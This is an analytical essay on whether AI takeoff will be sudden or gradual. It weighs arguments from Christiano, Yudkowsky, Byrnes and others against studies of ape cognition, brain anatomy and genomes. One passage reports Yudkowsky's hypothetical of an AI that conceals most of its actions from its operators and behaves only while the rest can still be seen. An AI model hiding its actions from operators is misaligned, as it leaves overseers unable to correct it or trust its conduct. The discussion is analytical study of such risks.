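It is harder to judge how many insights remain, partly because people mean different things by a "new paradigm". In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander lists six landmarks on the way to modern chatbots, from the neural networks of the 1950s to the step-by-step reasoning of 2024. He treats them as a family tree and asks how recent a common ancestor AGI and language models will share. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too. If so, most of the insights have already been found. But if a new method is closely related to language models, developers can probably combine the two, which would make its arrival less abrupt.

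### Many small gains

Hanson's main evidence is a large literature on economic and ecological innovation, in which the great majority of innovations bring small gains and fields improve through many little steps. He sees no sign that AI software differs from other software in this respect. He has asked people who disagree to assemble a dataset of software projects and show that some group of AI programs has unusually general and uneven gains.

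Even if most innovations are small, most of the progress can come from a few large ones. If 99 innovations each improve a technology by 1 per cent, together they make it about 2.7 times better. One more innovation that makes it ten times better contributes far more than the other 99 combined. To settle the matter, researchers would need to know what share of total progress comes from the largest innovations, which Hanson's dataset might show.

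Hanson also considers a version of the argument in which researchers gradually collect simple, general tools until a few obvious combinations of them can do almost any job. The team that found the last tool would then have an enormous advantage over the rest of the world. Hanson disagrees, but concedes that neither view is easy to prove wrong.

AI Impacts responds to the claim about simplicity by pointing out that society has invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. Even if simple inventions cause jumps more often than complicated ones, any particular simple invention is unlikely to cause one. Someone could answer that society has never invented anything both as simple and as valuable as general intelligence, but they would need a strong reason to think intelligence is so exceptional. With this reply, AI Impacts objects to inferring a jump from a simple insight, but leaves open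 whether there is a secret sauce.

A related objection is that if a simple and hugely profitable idea existed, somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that such ideas rarely go unnoticed for years, but he lists some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, and the mathematics of cause and effect, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. These examples show that obvious-looking ideas can be overlooked, but they are less useful for estimating how often this happens. Byrnes picked them because they had been overlooked, and suitcase makers, unlike AI companies, were not spending billions of dollars a year looking for new ideas.

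### The universality threshold

Some people who expect a jump think it will come at a universality threshold, a point past which a mind can learn any subject given enough time. In the essay he and Yudkowsky debated, Christiano says this idea is tempting because we tend to imagine a weak AI as a person with a handicap that shrinks over time. In that picture, the AI can learn whatever a person can once the handicap is gone, so it must have crossed the threshold along the way.

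Christiano answers that if universality is so useful, designers will build it in as early as they can, without waiting for the handicap to disappear, and will accept a system that is slow, expensive or worse at other things.

For example, suppose the first universal AI costs $1,000 to do work that a person does for $30. Customers would use it only where suitable people were very scarce. If its cost then halved every year, it would match the person's price after about five years, and its use would spread throughout that time. Nothing dramatic would have happened on the day AI first became universal.

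This answer fails if developers can't reach universality, however much money and time they spend, until somebody has the missing idea. Christiano recognises that this brings back the secret sauce, which he considers unlikely. In 2018 he even suspected that developers were already able to build universal AIs, which would keep learning without limit but so slowly that nobody had any reason to make them. He said the argument for this was too complicated to explain, so it carries little weight, and Yudkowsky couldn't see what it had to do with the speed of takeoff. But if Christiano was right, researchers had already passed the threshold without it making any practical difference.

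Yudkowsky also doubts that the first universal AI would be weak in every other way. Our ancestors couldn't write code, do precise arithmetic or read their own memories when they began to think deeply, whereas an AI might do all three from the start. So even a barely universal AI could be far more powerful than an early human. But the same skills would also have made earlier AIs useful, which is much of what Christiano predicts.

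### Does a slightly worse AI have slightly smaller effects?

Christiano's economic case for gradual progress depends on precursors, which are earlier, somewhat worse versions of a technology that already do part of its work. He argues that if a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could probably have raised half as much to train one that would merely transform the world. Whoever did so would have made enormous profits for six months, so it is hard to see why nobody would have tried.

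Yudkowsky expects that, whatever happens, people will be able to look back and find a precursor that resembled the decisive system. But it might be only a few hours older, and it might not have been able to do anything important. In his reply to Christiano, he objects that a precursor with 19 of the 20 critical insights doesn't necessarily have 95 per cent of the later system's intelligence.

How much the missing insight matters depends on how the insights combine. Suppose there are 20 insights and a system has 19 of them. If each contributes an equal and separate share, the system has 95 per cent of the ability it would have with all 20. If each doubles the system's ability, it has 50 per cent. If the system needs all 20 to work at all, it has none of that ability.

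A small gain in ability can also have a large effect. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing from its operators. It would have good reason to behave, because they would notice the other 5 per cent. An AI that could hide everything would not have that reason, so a small improvement in concealment could completely change how it behaves. He also asks where to find the company that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon, and he makes similar points about Bitcoin, the Wright Flyer and nuclear fission. He argues more generally that a design with 95 per cent of the technology need not have even 10 per cent of the impact, though people expect it to.

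Yudkowsky presents these cases only as counterexamples to a general rule, and they do show that the rule has exceptions. Christiano can accept exceptions, because his argument depends only on a strong tendency among technologies that many people are paying to improve. The strength of that tendency has to be judged from history, and a few memorable cases on either side can't establish it.

People who predict a sharp break also need to explain why they expect one. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, says Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect a clean division between AIs weak enough to study safely and AIs powerful enough to end human control. He guesses that they rely on a threshold like the one they see between chimpanzees and humans, and he considers such a threshold far from certain.

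### Shulman's coincidence

Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, raised a different difficulty during the 2021 debate. He expects AI to speed up AI research at some stage, with or without a secret sauce. Believers in the secret sauce also expect what Shulman called a "separate, additional miracle", in which somebody finds, at just about that time, an algorithm that has no cruder predecessors and causes an unprecedented jump.

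Suppose AI begins to transform AI research during a two-year period, and the missing insight is equally likely to arrive at any time in a fifty-year span that includes those two years. The chance that it arrives during them is then only 4 per cent. The chance is higher if one event helps to cause the other, since automated researchers would presumably find missing insights faster than people do. But in that case, self-improving AI would already be changing the world when the insight arrived.

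Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, replied that there was only one miracle, because one invention would bring both the jump and the self-improvement. He thinks of general intelligence as the ability to reason about messy physical situations over many steps, as people do in science and engineering. An AI with that ability could do AI research as well as particle physics and pharmacology.

Another participant suggested that Shulman's point made sense if AGI would come from larger versions of existing systems. Bensinger said he would expect leaps even then, once a system could reason about the physical world at all. The participant asked whether GPT-3, or a car driving itself on a motorway, already did this, though badly. Bensinger thought neither did, though he could see a case for GPT-3.

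If poor reasoning about the world counts as a weak form of general intelligence, then weak forms came first and people have been improving them ever since. Shulman thought the record supported this view, because AI systems were mastering a lot of mathematics and language with far less computing power than a brain has, and in many fields they had taken decades to pass human competence.

### Byrnes's version

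Byrnes avoids the coincidence by expecting the missing insight to come before any AI is good enough to take over AI research. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he counts an AI as AGI only if it could write a business plan, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without any human help. He thinks language models will never do this, but that a "brain-like" AI, which would learn the way the cortex does, eventually will.

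Byrnes also thinks such an AI would need very little preparation for each new job. The world's eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and a person who wants to take up industrial design or steer an unfamiliar robot works out how, without anyone running a research project for that occupation. He expects the same of brain-like AI.

Byrnes also guesses that one consumer graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, with a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the new method would take about 2 × 10²². One commenter estimated the computation in a human lifetime at very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, fifteen times more, and said that much would cost about $200,000 to buy. If Byrnes is right, there is already a vast overhang, and tens of thousands of groups could exploit it.

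Byrnes estimates that getting from the first impressive brain-like system to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research. In the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, the same step takes millions of person-years of research, much of it done by AI. Byrnes counts a system as impressive if, for example, it helps with AI research, opens up huge commercial opportunities or is visibly intelligent. Until such a system exists, he expects the method to look like an obscure specialty with a few enthusiasts and perhaps some profitable uses in robotics.

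Byrnes doesn't think the method will be easy to develop. He expects most of the work to come before anybody is impressed, because the two kinds of AI learn differently. Language models get most of their power by imitating human writing, so they became useful quickly but have trouble going beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to build its understanding from nothing. Byrnes compares it to children who grow up without a grammatical language and invent one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. An AI that could reach the human level this way could probably keep improving with more training time and little extra research.

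Byrnes considers a reply suggested by Christiano's reasoning. Developers could compensate for a poor algorithm early on by making an AI larger, running it faster or making more copies of it, so those gains would already be used up by the time the algorithm was good. Byrnes answers that a gradual takeoff would still require an obstacle that lets a system do impressive things but keeps it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. If researchers did get stuck, he adds, they could turn to a "neuroscience overhang", some 100,000 papers on how the brain works that would become much more useful once somebody understood the general outline.

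Bostrom's way of describing takeoff makes the structure of this view clearer. He treats the rate at which intelligence grows as a fraction:

rate of growth = effort applied to improving AI ÷ difficulty of improving it

People who expect language models to take off quickly usually think that progress will get much harder, but that AI will supply more than enough extra effort to compensate. Byrnes thinks progress will be so easy that a small team of people will be enough.

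Byrnes's argument is weak where it relies on there being no bottleneck in development. By his own account, nobody knows how the cortex works, and the dozens of theories about its layers contradict one another. It is hard to know what would slow the development of an algorithm that nobody has described, so his failure to think of an obstacle is only slight evidence that there isn't one.

### Greenblatt and Finnveden reply

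Greenblatt replied in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* that Byrnes had addressed a weak form of the opposing argument. The stronger form is that developers will have a worse version of the new method before they have a complete one, even if nobody has found the method yet. They could combine the worse version with language models, so its benefits would become part of the existing trend, although a big enough change might still steepen the trend.

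Greenblatt also expects the method to work first on a very large scale. To match top experts, an early version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, though it would already be better than them at some tasks. Researchers would then spend a long time making it as efficient as the brain, and this is the bottleneck that Byrnes couldn't find. Greenblatt thinks that more than a year before a gaming card could train a superintelligence, somebody with a much bigger cluster will have trained a system that automates large parts of AI research.

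Even going from the level of a skilled human to far beyond the best human may take a lot more computing power. Greenblatt roughly estimated from Go programs that crossing this gap, about 5.5 standard deviations of human ability, takes 30 to 300 times as much. He expected slower returns for AI in general, about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, crossing the same gap would take nearly 40,000 times as much.

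Finnveden argued that the brain must contain many innovations that were each useful when they appeared, because evolution keeps a change only if the slightly altered animal does at least as well as its relatives. If there were 20 such innovations, researchers who had found only some of them might have an AGI that was extremely expensive or about as capable as an unskilled worker, and they might need a lot more work to find the rest. He admitted that this argument was not conclusive, because one of the 20 could still account for most of the value.

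Another commenter pointed out that engineers who copy a finished machine may not follow the order in which it developed. Inventors improved the steam engine step by step, and each version ran. But someone who copies a modern engine part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place.

Byrnes mainly answered that neither Greenblatt nor Finnveden had contradicted his claim. He agreed that a brain-like AI would work badly before it worked well, and claimed only that it wouldn't impress anybody until it was almost finished, because it would first have to do something that language models could not. Its bad versions might precede superintelligence by 30 person-years of work or less.

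He was also sceptical about combining the two methods. He thought that the cortex was the important part, and that AI researchers already knew about the brain's other tricks and used those that helped. To explain his doubts about adding more imitation, he imagined a woman named Alice who automatically repeated whatever she heard Bob say in a given situation. She would learn less, because she would repeat things she didn't understand instead of asking Bob what he meant. Greenblatt replied that people do learn a great deal from one another's example, and that developers need only find some way to use human data, even if it differs from the brain's.

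Byrnes's answer protects his estimate, but partly by definition. If a brain-like AI counts as impressive only when it outdoes language models, then every improvement in language models shortens the distance between that point and superintelligence. Those improvements would also change the world in which the new method arrives. Byrnes compared language models to the older Go programs that AlphaGo overtook, and Greenblatt pointed out that this implied language models would automate a substantial part of human work first. That would be very different from a superintelligence appearing in a basement, in a world much like the present one.

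### What Byrnes said in 2026

Language models improved a great deal in the following months, especially as agents that write software. Early in 2026 Byrnes said that he had never had a firm opinion about how far they would get by then, but that their progress would probably have surprised him. He also stopped predicting a plateau, and now says that language models will keep improving but will never match the human brain in certain respects. He compared them to chess programs, which he said are still getting better at chess, though nobody thinks they will run companies.

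Byrnes most emphasizes the ability to build new knowledge on top of other new knowledge. A language model stores what it learned in training in its parameters, but anything it discovers later has to fit into its context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at once. He thinks a model might invent a new mathematical concept but could not then spend months developing a field around it. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of years with no new data. People in that position produced language, science and a global economy, and he doubts the models would.

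Developers could try retraining a model on its own conclusions. Byrnes expects that the model would learn its mistakes along with its discoveries, and that the mistakes would lead to more mistakes. One reader objected that developers could first check the conclusions through experiments or human experts, and train the model only on those that passed.

Byrnes also said that language models struggle more the further they get from anything people have already done. He guessed that if he spent a year inventing an unusual programming language and kept it off the internet, a coding agent would be worse at using it than he would be, though he said he wasn't certain.

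Greenblatt's comments led Byrnes to look into how language models had become more efficient, and in February 2026 he reported that he still stood by what he had written about the path to superintelligence. In July he added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* about the common belief that a long series of improved algorithms has made language models more efficient by many orders of magnitude. He finds this somewhat misleading, and where it is true he attributes the gains to the models' dependence on huge amounts of data and computing power, which he doesn't expect brain-like AI to share. If he is wrong and brain-like AI also needs years of efficiency improvements, 30 person-years is far too few.

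## What studies of apes, brains and genomes show about the gap

The human-chimpanzee argument has two testable premises, that people and chimpanzees differ little in biology and that they differ enormously in ability. People usually support the second with examples like power stations and spacecraft. But nobody has built a spacecraft alone, so these examples show what human societies can do and don't establish how far one human mind exceeds one ape mind.

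### The same tests for apes and children

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees were 3 to 21 years old and lived in African sanctuaries, and the orangutans lived at a care centre in Indonesia. The tasks took each participant three to five hours over several days. Ten tasks were physical, such as keeping track of hidden food, comparing quantities and using tools. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution.

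The researchers wanted to distinguish between two explanations of human ability. The children should have led by about the same amount on both kinds of task if people simply have more general intelligence, but only on the social tasks if people have a special talent for learning from and communicating with others.

| Correct answers, per cent | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
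| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Tracking a reward moved out of sight | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Working out what somebody was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |
| Gesturing to obtain a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |

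The percentages are useful only for comparing species, because guessing succeeds half or a third of the time on some tasks and never on others.

The averages support the second explanation, but the results on individual tasks fit it less well. Copying makes up a third of the social score, although each participant had only three attempts at it. Without copying, the children's lead on the social tasks would shrink from 38 points to about 20. The children also beat the chimpanzees on three of the four tasks about cause and effect. Herrmann and colleagues therefore suggest another possibility, that people are unusually good at understanding hidden causes, including other people's intentions.

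### Toddlers are not adults

Equal scores in this experiment are compatible with a very large gap between adults, because the children were two and a half, with most of their mental development ahead of them, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. The researchers chose young children to test them before school had much effect.

*Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber, 2014) compared 48 children with 49 chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages, from about two to four. At two, the children were ahead on social tasks but level with the apes on physical ones. By four, they were clearly ahead on both. The apes did not improve significantly on either kind of task over those years, though they were as attentive and motivated as the children.

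Wobber also followed 44 young apes for three years. Most of the children could choose a suitable tool by age three, but most of the apes could not until age seven. Copying an action was still uncommon among the apes at age eight.

So the equal scores on physical tasks at age two and a half were measured just before the children pull ahead, which weakens the claim that people are superior only in social skills. But four-year-olds have spent years talking and being taught by adults, so the experiment can't separate the effects of a better brain from those of better teaching.

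Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) argue in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* that many such comparisons are unfair to apes. They examined nine studies that reported human superiority, including the one by Herrmann and colleagues. In all nine, researchers tested the apes in cages and the children outside them. The children had also grown up with people who pointed at things and handed them back and forth every day, while most of the apes had not. In an older experiment on finding hidden objects, the apes as a group understood pointing less well than the children did. But when Leavens looked separately at the two apes raised by people, they did about as well as the children.

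Two animals are too few to settle much, but they suggest that upbringing accounts for some of the measured gap. Wobber found no significant difference on social tasks between orphaned apes and apes raised by their mothers, but neither group was raised the way German toddlers are. The criticism applies mostly to social tasks, where the measured gap is largest, so if it is right, untrained apes and children differ less than the scores suggest. Upbringing explains much less of the gap in language. Apes that people raised and taught have learned hundreds of signs or symbols, but none has held the kind of conversation that an ordinary four-year-old can.

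### Ayumu and the numbers

In a famous 2007 experiment, a chimpanzee seemed to have a better memory than people. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa briefly showed five numerals at random places on a touch screen, then covered each with a white square. Participants had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath. According to Science News Explores' *Primate memory showdown*, students got about 80 per cent of the sequences right when the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds, and a young chimpanzee named Ayumu did about as well. At 210 milliseconds, the students fell to about 40 per cent, but Ayumu still got about 79 per cent.

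Ayumu had practised the task over many sessions, but the students hadn't practised at all. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, trained two people, who then matched Ayumu's accuracy. *Humans 1, Chimps 0* (Collins, 2024) recounts that a year later Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson trained two students to do better than the chimpanzee. Results from four trained people can't show how well the average person would do, but they refute the idea that this kind of memory is beyond human adults.

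It is harder to say how much better humans are at working memory, which holds information while somebody is using it. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) reviewed experiments and concluded that chimpanzees can hold about two items, give or take one, compared with the traditional figure of seven, give or take two, for human adults. That would put chimpanzees at the level of four- or five-year-old children. Other researchers got a higher figure when they tested how well chimpanzees remembered which boxes they had already searched. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees’ working memory is remarkably similar to our own* reports that the best performers remembered at least four items, and that one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven.

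The figures may conflict because the tasks measure different things. In *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees* (2022), Völter, Reindl and colleagues gave 185 children and 55 chimpanzees nine tasks, three each for working memory, self-control and switching attention. In both species, results on the three tasks for each ability had too little in common to show that the tasks measured a single skill. A score on one memory task is therefore a poor guide to memory in general, and "two against seven" is not a precise ratio.

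Even if the ratio is right, it is much smaller than the difference in what the two species have achieved. It could still matter a great deal if many useful activities require keeping three or four things in mind at once, because an animal that can hold only two would fail at all of them. This would be the kind of threshold where several parts must all work together. The memory experiments are compatible with such a threshold, but they weren't designed to look for one.

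### Newer experiments, and the limits of the tests

Recent work has generally found more reasoning in other primates than researchers once expected. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), chimpanzees kept their first opinion when the evidence against it was weak and changed their minds when it was strong. Scholars had long treated this skill as a hallmark of human rationality, according to Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*. *Monkeys Have Geometric Skills On Par With Human Preschoolers, Study Suggests* (Cockerill, 2026) reports a similar continuity between monkeys and humans in geometry.

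Results on logic are more mixed. *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* tested whether apes can work out that if food is in one of two cups and one is empty, it must be in the other. As a group, the apes did well in the first experiment but worse in the second, when the researchers added control trials.

Many findings about apes also depend on the same few animals. *EVApeCognition* describes a dataset covering 150 publications from one research centre in Leipzig, which were based on only 81 apes.

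Tests on other animals raise doubts about the tasks. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave Herrmann's tasks to 18 monkeys, and the results were largely comparable to those of the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens also do about as well as great apes, though a raven's brain weighs about 15 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that parrots did worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but similarly on social ones, even though the parrots often did no better than chance.

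Perhaps all these animals have similar basic skills, and a much bigger brain adds little to them. Or perhaps the tasks are too coarse to detect the differences. Either way, it is risky to conclude from the similar scores of toddlers and chimpanzees that human and ape minds are nearly equal. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that individual people are far better than apes at copying and language from early childhood, and clearly better at handling objects by age four, but that the gap is moderate on many of the skills researchers can measure.

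### A scaled-up primate brain

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a way to count a brain's cells by dissolving the tissue into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in small samples. In *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain an isometrically scaled-up primate brain* (2009), Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues used this method on the brains of four men and found an average of 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry signals. About 69 billion were in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and 16 billion were in the cortex.

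| | Human | Chimpanzee | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | about 1,350 cm³ | about 390 cm³ | 3.5 |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 86 billion | about 28 billion | 3.1 |
| Neurons in the cortex | 16 billion | about 7.4 billion | 2.2 |

The chimpanzee figures are less certain than the human ones. Herculano-Houzel estimated the total from the pattern in other primates. The cortical figure comes from Christine Collins, Jon Kaas and colleagues, who in 2016 counted 3.7 billion neurons in one half of one chimpanzee's cortex. Doubling that gives 7.4 billion. If these numbers are about right, the two species differ less in cortical neurons than in brain volume.

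Herculano-Houzel concluded that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. Rodent species with more neurons also have larger neurons, so brain size increases much faster than neuron count from one species to another. She calculated that a rodent with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human has, would need a brain weighing about 35 kilograms. Among primates, brain size increases roughly in proportion to neuron count, so a primate with 86 billion neurons should have a brain about the size of ours.

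This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's description, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, of a "larger and slightly upgraded version of the same hardware". But a neuron count doesn't measure how the neurons are connected or when the connections form, and both differ between the species.

In 2008 James Rilling and colleagues used brain scans to compare the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that links areas involved in language, in humans, chimpanzees and macaque monkeys. In humans it reaches far into the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain. That part of the bundle is much smaller in chimpanzees, and the researchers could hardly find it in macaques.

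Human brains also take longer to develop. Xiling Liu and colleagues measured the activity of genes that help build synapses, the connections between neurons, in the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning. They reported in 2012 that this activity peaks in the first year of life in chimpanzees and macaques, but at around five years in people. In the same year, Daniel Miller and colleagues found that a chimpanzee's cortex has roughly its full amount of myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, by sexual maturity. Human brains keep adding myelin into adulthood.

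A human child has more neurons than a young chimpanzee and a much longer period in which experience can shape their connections. Researchers don't know how much of the gap in ability comes from each difference. This matters for the argument about AI because an enlarged chimpanzee brain, with a chimpanzee's wiring and childhood, might not be much like a human brain.

### What the 1 per cent figure leaves out

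The familiar figure of a 1 per cent difference between human and chimpanzee DNA comes from comparing stretches that line up in both species and counting the single letters that differ. *Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome* (2005) reports about 35 million such letters, or 1.2 per cent of the DNA compared.

To see what this leaves out, suppose someone copies a 1,000-word essay, changes ten words and repeats a 100-word paragraph. The two versions differ by 1 per cent if you compare only the parts that line up, and by about 10 per cent if you include the repeated paragraph, although it adds no new information.

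Genomes also gain, lose, copy and rearrange long stretches of DNA. The 2005 consortium found that insertions and deletions affected more letters than single-letter changes did, even though the chimpanzee sequence still had many gaps. Those gaps were often in highly repetitive regions, which older methods couldn't reconstruct.

Researchers have since filled in nearly all of them. In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (*Nature*, 2025), DongAhn Yoo, Evan Eichler and colleagues described almost complete genomes for chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas, two kinds of orangutan and siamangs, a species of gibbon. Single-letter differences between people and chimpanzees still came to only about 1.5 per cent. But between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of an ape genome, depending on the species, either did not align with the human genome or did not match it one to one. The chimpanzee was near the bottom of that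 range.

Most of the unmatched DNA is in repetitive regions that change quickly, often contain few genes, and can vary a lot from one person to another, so it doesn't make people and chimpanzees eight or ten times more different than biologists thought. Any percentage is a poor measure of biological difference because it counts a DNA letter that does nothing the same as one that changes the brain.

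The genetic changes that matter could be a small fraction of the genome and still be too numerous to call a tweak. Roughly half of the 35 million single-letter differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes arose on the human side. If only one in a thousand of those affects the body or mind, that leaves about 17,000 changes. The real fraction is unknown, so we can't confirm from the genome that our ancestors needed only a few.

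Some single changes do seem to have had large effects, though. Among living species, only humans have the gene ARHGAP11B. It began as a partial copy of an older gene about five million years ago, after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. A later change to one letter of its DNA altered the protein it makes. In 2015 Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues reported that adding the gene to developing mice increased the number of cells that produce cortical neurons, and that some of the mice developed folds in the normally smooth cortex.

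In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues put the gene into marmosets, which are small monkeys. The fetuses developed a larger, more folded cortex. The researchers ended the pregnancies for ethical reasons, so nobody knows whether the animals would have been more intelligent.

The NOTCH2NL genes, another group of copied genes found only in people, delay the brain's stem cells from turning into neurons, which gives the cells more time to multiply. *Human-Specific NOTCH2NL Genes Affect Notch Signaling and Cortical Neurogenesis* (Ian Fiddes, David Haussler and colleagues, 2018) linked them to a region of the genome where missing DNA often leads to an unusually small head and extra DNA to an unusually large one. Both kinds of change can also cause developmental disorders, so a larger brain doesn't always work better.

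These genes are fairly good evidence for part of Yudkowsky's argument. A small genetic change can make a cortex grow more while barely adding to the 1 per cent figure. But neither experiment links one gene to a large gain in intelligence. Many other changes, in wiring, diet, childhood and the control of growth, may have been needed before extra neurons were worth having.

### From bigger brains to bigger computers

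AI Impacts describes an argument based on the assumption that size was the main difference between ape and human brains. If roughly tripling a brain's size turned an ape into a person, ability must rise very steeply with size, so developers should get disproportionately better AI by using more hardware. The argument also rests on evidence that people with bigger brains tend to be more intelligent, and that differences in intelligence within the human range seem to matter a great deal for tasks such as inventing new theories in physics.

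The evidence from differences among people is weak. In *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences*, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) combined 88 studies and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores, so brain volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. If the standard deviation of human brain volume is about 120 cubic centimetres, people whose brains are that much larger than average will score about 3.6 IQ points higher on average.

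A chimpanzee's brain is about 960 cubic centimetres smaller than a person's, which is eight times the spread in brain size among people. Extending the relationship between brain size and IQ among people to chimpanzees would predict a gap of only 29 IQ points, no more than the gap between many pairs of ordinary people. That prediction can't be taken literally, because a pattern found within one species need not hold between two. But variation among people gives no sign of the steep curve that the argument depends on. Either the curve is much steeper somewhere between apes and people, or something other than brain size explains much of the difference in intelligence.

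Even a steep curve would not be enough for a sudden jump in AI, because developers would already be using any cheap way to get better results, as AI Impacts says about overhangs. A company that could double its revenue by making a model 20 per cent larger would not wait until the model was close to human level to try it.

Evolution could leave such a gain unused because extra brain tissue needs a lot of energy. The human brain is about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest. In *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons in human evolution* (2012), Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel calculated that a large ape eating raw food would not have enough hours in the day to feed both its body and a human-sized brain. They suggested that cooking removed this limit by providing more energy from the same food. Other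 researchers dispute the importance of cooking, but the general point about energy is sound. A change that made energy easier to get could have allowed brains to grow quickly after a long period of little growth.

AI could jump in a similar way if developers suddenly had many times more money or chips. That increase would cause the jump, and the shape of the curve would only determine its size.

Language models have also already grown by far more than a factor of three or four without a takeoff. Yudkowsky and Soares cite an unofficial estimate that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, about 1,200 times as many as GPT-2 had four years earlier. That is slightly more than five fourfold increases, or one every nine or ten months on average. The models became far more capable over those four years, though a more decisive step could still come.

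### Brain volume and parameter count

The comparison is also shaky because brain volume and parameter count measure different things. Volume includes blood vessels, supporting cells and the insulation around nerve fibres, and the number of neurons in a cubic centimetre varies greatly between species. Neuron counts are hard to interpret too. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times as many as in a human brain, but about 98 per cent of them were in the cerebellum. In 2014 another group estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its cortex, about twice as many as a human has. Pilot whales have not developed science, but this may be partly because they lack hands, so it is hard to tell how well the count measures intelligence.

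A parameter in a neural network is more like a synapse than a neuron, because it sets how strongly one part of the network affects another. The human cortex has about 150 trillion synapses, over 80 times the estimated number of parameters in GPT-4. By this count GPT-4 was probably smaller than a chimpanzee's brain too, yet it could write essays and computer programs. We therefore can't tell from brain anatomy how large an AI must be to match people at a task.

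Parameter counts are unreliable even for comparing one AI with another. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, so two models of the same total size can do very different amounts of computation. The amount of training also matters. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind compared two language models trained with about the same number of arithmetic operations: Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, and Chinchilla, which had 70 billion but was trained on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on most tests, although the comparison between chimpanzees and people would suggest that the larger model should do better.

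Training compute is a somewhat better equivalent for brain size, because it depends on both the size of the learner and how long it learns. If a person has three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee and spends twice as long growing up, the human advantage is about sixfold by this crude measure. But counting neurons or operations leaves out differences in what the learner learns from. Chinchilla and Gopher learned from similar kinds of text, while a child in a German city and a young chimpanzee in a forest learn from very different surroundings.

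## Whether culture explains the human jump, and how sudden it was

Children learn to count, cook and read almost entirely from people who learned from other people. Researchers use the term "cumulative culture" for knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. It offers a rival explanation of the gap between chimpanzees and humans. A person may be only a moderately better learner than an ape, and most of the difference in achievement may come from discoveries stored over thousands of generations.

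The timing gives the cultural explanation some support. People who lived 300,000 years ago already had brains about as large as ours, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. Most of the gap in achievement therefore appeared while brain size hardly changed. This still leaves open why humans accumulate knowledge and chimpanzees mostly don't.

### Copying and forgetting

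A skill can improve only while somebody still has it. Suppose each person who has a skill teaches one learner, who learns it correctly with probability *p*. The chain of teaching lasts 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) attempts on average, counting the one that fails. Raising accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent, as in Ngo's example, doubles the average from ten attempts to twenty.

| Chance of a correct copy | Average length of the chain | Chance that the skill survives 50 copies |
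|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 5 | 1 in 70,000 |
| 90 per cent | 10 | 1 in 200 |
| 95 per cent | 20 | 1 in 13 |
| 99 per cent | 100 | 3 in 5 |

Doubling the length of a chain has a much larger effect if skills give rise to other skills. Suppose one copying attempt in 15 also produces a useful new skill, which then starts a chain of its own. At 90 per cent accuracy, each skill leads to about 0.67 new ones before it disappears. At 95 per cent, it leads to about 1.33. After ten rounds, a group that started with 100 skills would have about 2 in the first case and nearly 1,800 in the second. As with neutrons in a pile of uranium, the number grows only if each one leads to more than one new one on average.

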